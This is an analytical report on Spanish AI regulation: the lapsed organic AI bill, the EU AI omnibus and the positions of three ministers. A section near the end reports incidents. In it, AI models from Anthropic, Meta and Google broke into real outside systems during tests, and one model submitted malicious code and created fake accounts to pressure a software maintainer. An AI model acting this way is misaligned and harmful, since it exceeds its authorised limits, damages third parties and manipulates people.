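The bill added the inventory and the delegates to the 2025 draft. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital said that many people had asked for such measures in the public consultation. Other changes softened the law. The bill dropped the draft's minimum fines, which started at €7.5 million or 2 percent of turnover for banned practices, and kept only the maximums. It cut the maximum for serious breaches from 2 to 1 percent of turnover. It also reclassified ignoring a supervisor's orders from "very serious" to "serious", which lowered the maximum fine.

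The draft had assigned supervision of AI in elections to the Central Electoral Board. The bill gave this work to AESIA, but only once a further law had made the agency independent. The government promised to start on that law within six months. It would give AESIA's directors fixed terms, limit the grounds for dismissing them and ban instructions from outside. By setting this condition, the government came close to admitting that an agency inside a ministry should not police election technology.

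The ministry had presented the draft as an ordinary law, but the final bill was for an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress. Only three provisions required that form: two on police use of biometric identification and one changing the electoral law.

Jove Villares (2025) examined where the draft's many supervisors were likely to overlap and need to coordinate. For example, a recruitment tool that analyses faces could concern both AESIA and the AEPD. Under the final bill, an authority whose decision affected another would have had to request a report from that authority, due within ten working days. AESIA would also have chaired a joint committee, though its decisions would not have bound the CGPJ or the independent authorities. These provisions would have helped supervisors coordinate, but a company could still have faced two that disagreed.

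AEDAF, the association of tax advisers, also proposed changes to the bill in its *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica* (2026). The provision closest to its members' work would have kept the tax agency's anti-fraud algorithms secret wherever disclosure might make them less effective. There is a good reason for this, since a tax evader who knows what triggers an inspection can avoid it. But secrecy would have made it harder for honest taxpayers to find out whether a faulty system had singled them out.

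The inventory had the same weakness. It had to list only the companies and public bodies involved and each system's category, and it left out many systems for defence, security and fraud detection. In September 2025 the Supreme Court had gone much further in a single case, ordering the government to let a transparency group see the source code of a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount.

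Public bodies that broke the rules would have received a warning and an order to fix the problem, but no fine. The AI Act permits this exemption, and fining a ministry mostly moves money from one public account to another. But the exemption leaves the weakest deterrent in places such as benefit offices, where people cannot switch to another provider.

### The EU's AI omnibus

While the Spanish bill was moving slowly, the EU amended the AI Act. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

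Spain used the negotiations to press for a ban on AI-made sexual deepfakes after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, caused an outcry by producing nude images of women and children. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital says that Spain initiated the ban with France's support and that the EU agreement was reached on 7 May. Other governments and the European Parliament had to agree, so Spain shares the credit, but the ban is the clearest case of López's ministry helping to add a new prohibition to EU law.

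The omnibus adds bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Both bans apply to selling the systems as well as using them.

The cabinet approved the Spanish bill almost three weeks after the EU agreement, but the bill's article on banned practices listed only the eight original bans. Unless Congress amended that article, Spain would have no fine under the AI Act for the ban it had promoted. Germany's implementing law of 28 July, by contrast, already took account of the omnibus, according to the August briefing file for Spanish deputies, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

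The omnibus also gave companies and governments more time on several duties:

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans on sexual imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
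| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Generative AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. High-risk systems on sale before their deadline are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes substantially. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not define "substantially". Companies therefore have a reason to launch these systems before the deadline and limit later design changes.

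### What Spain lacks without the bill

In August the bill was still with the committee, according to the Congreso de los Diputados. It lapsed when parliament dissolved in early October. Congress's website then listed 89 pending government bills, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). elDiario.es reported in *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) that a bill to protect minors online also lapsed. The government's 2025 version of that bill would have made it a crime to spread sexual deepfakes of real people without their permission.

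The AI Act's bans and disclosure duties still bind companies in Spain, and people can rely on them in court. The European Commission can also enforce the rules for general-purpose models. But Spain lacks a statutory division of work among its supervisors and a national system of AI Act penalties. AESIA's founding royal decree provides for penalties, but, as the ministry explained when it presented the bill, Law 40/2015 requires a statute to set the offences, fines and procedure.

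In March 2025 the ministry had said that supervisors could use the draft's penalties against banned systems from 2 August that year. That was also the EU deadline for naming national authorities and setting penalties. Spain missed it by a wide margin, but other countries were also behind. Ireland had named its authorities in July 2025 but was still debating its main AI bill a year later, and France's legislation was also unfinished in August 2026. The omnibus makes the delay less harmful for high-risk systems, because a new government has a year before most of those duties begin. The delay already matters for the bans and for deepfakes, because Spain's constitution forbids retroactive penalties and a future law will not apply to breaches that ended before it took effect.

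### Two cases, under the bill and today

Suppose a Spanish retailer with €2 billion in annual turnover publishes a video advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of a famous footballer recommends its products. The footballer never agreed to this, and the retailer doesn't tell viewers that the video is fake.

Under the bill, anyone could have complained through AESIA's single complaints desk. AESIA would have investigated the missing label, which breaches Article 50(4) of the AI Act and would have been a serious offence under Article 21 of the bill. The maximum fine would have been 1 percent of turnover, or €20 million. For a small agency with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would have been €100,000.

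In early December 2026 the duty to label the video applies, but AESIA has no statutory power to fine the retailer for ignoring it. The AEPD can act on different grounds, because using someone's face and voice without a legal basis breaches Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The maximum fine for that is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, which for this retailer is €80 million, four times the maximum under the bill. This route is realistic because the AEPD has already fined someone for circulating AI-made nude images. The footballer can also sue for damages. But the AEPD would be punishing the misuse of the footballer's data rather than the missing label. If the video instead showed a fake beach beside a hotel, it would involve no personal data, and consumer authorities would handle it as misleading advertising.

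Suppose the same retailer uses AI to read emotions in the voices of its call-centre staff and dismisses those who sound unmotivated. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans this, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. Article 14 of the bill would have made it a very serious offence, investigated by AESIA and punishable by a maximum fine of 7 percent of turnover, or €140 million. AESIA could also have ordered the retailer to switch the system off.

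Today the ban applies without that fine. The AEPD can investigate how the retailer uses the recordings and fine it up to €80 million under the GDPR, and the labour inspectorate can look at working conditions. A dismissed employee can challenge the dismissal in a labour court, citing the ban directly, and may get the job back, but first has to find out that the software was listening.

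## What each minister has said about AI risk and regulation

All three ministers supported the AI Act, but they have stressed different dangers and talked differently about the companies that build AI. Calviño and Escrivá presented AI mainly as a way to raise productivity, with rules to help people trust it, while López talks about AI as a fight over power.

### Calviño: trust as minister, capital at the EIB

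The 2020 AI strategy is the fullest account of how Calviño's ministry saw AI. Alongside its economic goals, it aimed for trust, humanist values and inclusion. It dealt mostly with social harms, such as algorithms that discriminate and a digital economy that leaves women and rural areas behind.

In November 2023, while Calviño was in charge of digital policy, Spain signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of problems in controlling them. Diplomats negotiate such declarations, which are not binding, so Spain's signature is weak evidence of Calviño's own priorities.

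Calviño has been president of the European Investment Bank (EIB) since January 2024, so she now finances technology instead of regulating it. In 2025 the bank launched TechEU, a programme through which it aims to provide €70 billion in loans, guarantees and equity by 2027 and to bring total investment to €250 billion. The money is for AI, health, clean technology, defence and other fields. In December 2025 the EIB also agreed with the European Commission to help bidders for AI gigafactories turn their plans into projects that lenders would finance. The Spanish consortium is an obvious candidate for that help because it still has to raise most of its money.

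At the EIB, Calviño has argued for simpler rules, a more complete single market and more capital for growing companies. This is consistent with her time in government, when Spain put €1 billion into the European Tech Champions Initiative in 2023. The initiative is an EIB Group fund meant to ensure that larger technology companies don't have to look for money outside Europe. The EU governments that own the bank expect its president to talk about investment, so her change of emphasis may have more to do with the job than with her views.

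### Escrivá: productivity as minister, stability at the Bank of Spain

Escrivá inherited an AI Act that was almost finished, and his 2024 strategy was mostly about building and using AI. He was more active on protecting children. In July 2024 he presented an app that would let people prove they were adults before opening a pornographic website, without telling the site who they were.

During his term, Spain also backed a ministerial statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 that raised the loss of human control. The severe risks it listed included models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

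Escrivá has been governor of the Bank of Spain since September 2024, and the Bank approaches AI as a bank supervisor. Supervisors worry about lenders that cannot explain why a model refused a loan, banks that all depend on the same few technology suppliers, and trading systems that all react to bad news in the same way at once. The Bank's financial stability reports have also warned that high share prices, especially those of American technology companies, could fall sharply. These are the Bank's positions, and a governor has much less freedom than a minister to campaign for his own views.

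### López: power in a few hands

López set out his argument most fully in two talks. The first was in Barcelona on 14 May 2026, at a conference on digital rights where he spoke with the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. He said that "a power in very few hands" was shaping energy, education, defence and privacy, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López defiende una alianza con las potencias medias* (2026). His example was the owner of a messaging network who had sent all its Spanish users a message attacking Sánchez. The example illustrates private power over public debate well, but it has little to do with AI.

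In the second talk, at Mexico's national university on 5 September, he called the concentration of AI, chips and computing power in a few countries and companies "an alarming threat" to the digital and democratic sovereignty of states (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *Óscar López*, 2026). He asked who would be at the centre of AI: a duopoly of great powers, "technofascism", or a "wild and autonomous AI".

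López tends to treat the concentration of AI in too few companies and the fact that those companies are all American or Chinese as one problem, but they need different solutions. A government can address concentration through competition law or by requiring companies to open their systems to rivals. To reduce its dependence on foreign companies, Spain needs to build or finance alternatives, and one large Spanish company would be enough. By combining the two problems, López leaves open whether he would object to a European monopoly.

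López proposes an alliance of middle powers, countries with some influence but no AI giants. In Barcelona he called it a "third technological way" and in Mexico a "third digital way". Spain, Mexico, Japan and others would agree on compatible data formats, support open models and cooperate on supercomputing. Universities and poorer regions would get computing power that big companies now reserve for themselves, and the models would handle languages such as Nahuatl, Mixtec, Basque and Catalan. He also wants the United Nations to act as referee.

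Parts of this already exist. Any Mexican university can download ALIA, for example, but even ALIA depended on processors from Nvidia, an American company. An alliance of middle powers could share the cost of public research and bargain better with suppliers, though it would still buy most of its chips from Nvidia, as everyone else does.

### The harms he names

López has been consistent about the harms he wants rules to prevent. In October 2025 he described fake news and disinformation as a "Trojan horse" inside democracies, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. In April 2026 he addressed AESIA's new panel of about thirty experts, which will work on AI's effects on women, minors, disinformation and employment, according to the ministry's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026).

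He spoke most urgently in Geneva on 6 July, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. He said AI's benefits "will be crushed by its risks" unless governments act at once, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *España impulsa una coalición internacional para proteger a los menores* (2026). The next day Spain launched a coalition to protect children from harmful AI, joined by sixteen other countries, including France, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, along with UNICEF and the European Commission. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *España lanza con una veintena de países y organizaciones la Coalición Internacional* (2026) lists their commitments to develop safe systems, exchange good practice and give children a real say in the design of AI that affects them. The commitments carry no penalties or deadlines. Still, getting that many governments to sign within two days is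 decent diplomacy, and the ban on sexual deepfakes in the EU omnibus shows that Spain can sometimes turn this kind of campaign into law.

### Does regulation help growth?

López goes further than most defenders of regulation in arguing that safety requires no loss of growth. On 27 May 2026, the day after the cabinet approved the AI bill, he told the digital economy association ADigital that regulation "will end up working in favour" of competitiveness, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El ministro Óscar López asegura que “el renacimiento económico español le debe* (2026). He reasons that Europe can create a recognised standard for trustworthy AI and that customers will prefer products that meet it. Ara's *López defends Spanish government regulations in technology* (2026) reports from Barcelona that he admits the European model "is not the fastest or the cheapest" but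 considers it the most reliable.

This could be right for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which have a lot to lose from a bad system. But an American company can meet the European standard too, and then the label gives European companies no advantage at home.

He has offered three pieces of evidence, none of them very good. The first is a comparison with banking. In Barcelona he recalled how financial products "got out of hand" before the crash of 2008 and said that bank regulation had not hurt the sector's competitiveness. The comparison works as a warning against acting too late, but it is less convincing on cost, because compliance is a fixed expense that large banks absorb far more easily than small ones, and the same would be true of AI companies.

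The second is OpenAI's decision to open an office in Madrid. On 11 June López said that it proved Spain's approach "makes us more competitive", according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López afirma que “apostar por la regulación de la IA* (2026). But the AI Act applies equally in Milan and Lisbon, so it cannot explain why OpenAI chose Madrid, and Spain's own AI bill had only just reached Congress. At most, the office shows that regulation did not deter the company.

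At Davos in January, López cited Spain's economic growth, which was faster than that of the other large eurozone countries. He said the data "confirm" that economic policy and digital regulation had gone hand in hand (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *Óscar López defiende en Davos el modelo digital europeo*, 2026). Immigration, tourism and EU recovery money are much more likely causes of the growth.

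López also supported the AI omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Welcoming a delay is awkward for someone who says that rules help companies, although a government can sensibly want both clear rules and time to prepare for them. Nobody can measure what the main duties cost until they apply.

### Altman, marketing and the fear of innovation

In a speech in Mexico City, López mentioned a recent attack by an AI system on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The ministry's account of the speech does not identify the system or its developer. The attack had alarmed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among others. López said he was glad that Altman "has become aware" but that Altman should have reacted much earlier, to disinformation, hate speech, deepfakes of children and data centres' use of 30 percent of Ireland's water.

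The water figure is almost certainly a mistake. Data centres used about 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and López was probably thinking of a figure like that. He is also a little unfair to Altman, who asked the US Senate to regulate powerful models in May 2023 and that month signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. López's main objection is that Altman worried about the wrong things.

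By mid-September, Spanish media were covering the warnings widely. Mora (2026), in *Qué hay detrás de la advertencia de los responsables del sector*, described the alarm caused by statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk and asked whether the danger was real or a manoeuvre to gain control. On 14 September, López said that "there is no need to fear innovation" and that Spain was very well placed on regulation, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026). Three days later, Europa Press' *Óscar López ve "una parte de marketing" en las alertas* (2026) reported that he saw "a part of marketing" in the developers' warnings and called for regulation.

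It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives when it calls its product dangerous, because it is also calling the product powerful. El Salto's *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026) went much further, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of making a business out of a danger they create. It noted that their call to slow down came with a request for an antitrust exemption, and that shares in cybersecurity companies soared afterwards while chip makers' shares sank. The request for an exemption deserves suspicion, since competitors who agree to slow down can also agree on other things. The share prices are weaker evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not cybersecurity companies.

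The break-ins of 2026 are harder to explain as marketing, because admitting them exposes a company to lawsuits and makes it look careless to customers such as banks. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. It explained in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, as CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google did too, according to The Indian Express's September article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

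The best evidence came after López spoke, from the UK AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

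This shows that models can do real damage outside a test when people set the test up badly, but not that AI is about to escape human control for good. López's remark is reasonable if he meant that the companies exaggerate and have motives of their own, but it isn't a valid reason to discount the risk. He does not seem to have meant it as one, since less than two weeks earlier he had used the Hugging Face attack to argue for regulation.

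In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three leading Spanish AI researchers take a similar position, calling talk of extinction a smokescreen for more immediate problems. But they also want people to call the hacks "cybercrimes" and the developers to be directly liable, which is more specific than anything López proposed in these speeches.

His own proposals are broad. In Geneva he asked for standards with safety by design, scientific evidence and human oversight. In March he had called for transparent algorithms and for executives to take responsibility, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López defiende la soberanía digital de España* (2026). These proposals are sensible, but they do not specify how a company must isolate a model during a dangerous test, or who checks that it has. The AI Act comes closer by requiring developers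 of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, secure their systems and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Those duties apply to models on the EU market, so an unreleased model in a Californian laboratory is harder to regulate.

On 21 September, ten weeks before he lost the election, Sánchez himself called for strict regulation so that AI would not be left to "tecnoligarcas", or tech oligarchs (Navarro, 2026, *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA y advierte*). He also announced a 12-month plan to make AI safe, govern it and speed up its use in companies (El Español, 2026, *Pedro Sánchez busca impulsar un nuevo contrato social para la IA*).

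### Too heavy for business, too friendly to it

López has critics on both sides. Industry groups and PP-led regional governments are fighting his data-centre decree. In *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, Dans (2025), a business-school professor, asked whether large fines for unlabelled AI content would protect democracy or become a legal barrier to innovation. The question is fair, but Dans mistakenly applied the draft law's top fine, which was for banned practices, to missing labels. A small company would have had more reason to worry about the paperwork than about the maximum fine.

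The opposite complaint is that López attacks technology companies in speeches but helps them in practice. Two days after the Barcelona talk, Jot Down's *Óscar López, mucho ruido y pocas nueces* (2026) called him a lobbyist for the "tecnoligarquías" who does not respect authors' rights. "Lobbyist" is too strong for a minister who helped to ban a category of AI product. But four weeks later he celebrated OpenAI's new office as a vote of confidence in Spain, which is odd for a minister who attacks technology companies in his speeches.

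The copyright complaint has more substance. AI companies train their models on books, articles and music, often without asking or paying. López often talks about protecting Spanish culture and languages, yet the ministry's long accounts of his Barcelona and Mexico City talks include nothing about paying the people who write in those languages. In his defence, the culture ministry is responsible for copyright. In late 2024 it proposed collective licences for AI training, then withdrew the plan a few weeks later after many creators objected. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it does not set a price for using copyrighted work.

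El Salto also accused the government of handing ownership of computing power to Telefónica and ACS. This is partly right, because private shareholders would control the gigafactory company, but the state would own almost half of it. El Salto also objected that the government had adopted the industry's own category of "frontier model". This matters less than it sounds. Any law on the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, and a category that a company came up with can still be useful, though it would be dangerous to let companies decide which models belong in it.

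López got support from the government's International Advisory Council on AI on 8 October, seven weeks before the election. Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026) reported that the council backed regulation and stressed ethical, transparent AI centred on human rights. Véliz, a member of the council, had already agreed with López on stage in May. Governments rarely appoint advisers who think their main policy is a mistake, so the endorsement adds expertise to his case but little independent support.

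### The three compared

For Calviño and Escrivá, the table mostly reflects strategies and international texts from their time as minister. For López it reflects his speeches.

| Question | Calviño | Escrivá | López |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which harms? | Discrimination, digital exclusion, the gender gap | Children's access to pornography | Concentrated power, disinformation, sexual deepfakes, harm to minors |
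| Loss of human control? | In the Bletchley Declaration, which Spain signed | In the Seoul statement, which Spain backed | Raised in Mexico City as a "wild and autonomous AI", without a detailed remedy |
| Who should regulate? | The EU, with a Spanish supervisor | The EU, with AESIA | The EU and AESIA, with the UN as global referee |
| Do rules cost growth? | Rules build trust; at the EIB, she wants them simpler | Oversight belongs in the same strategy as wider use of AI | No, they will help in the end |

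The biggest change is that López names who he blames for harm, whereas the strategies of 2020 and 2024 treated it mostly as something that good design and supervision could prevent. His approach has probably drawn more public attention to AI than another strategy document would have. It has also made regulation sound like a left-wing cause, which may hurt his bill now that a right-wing majority will decide what happens to it.
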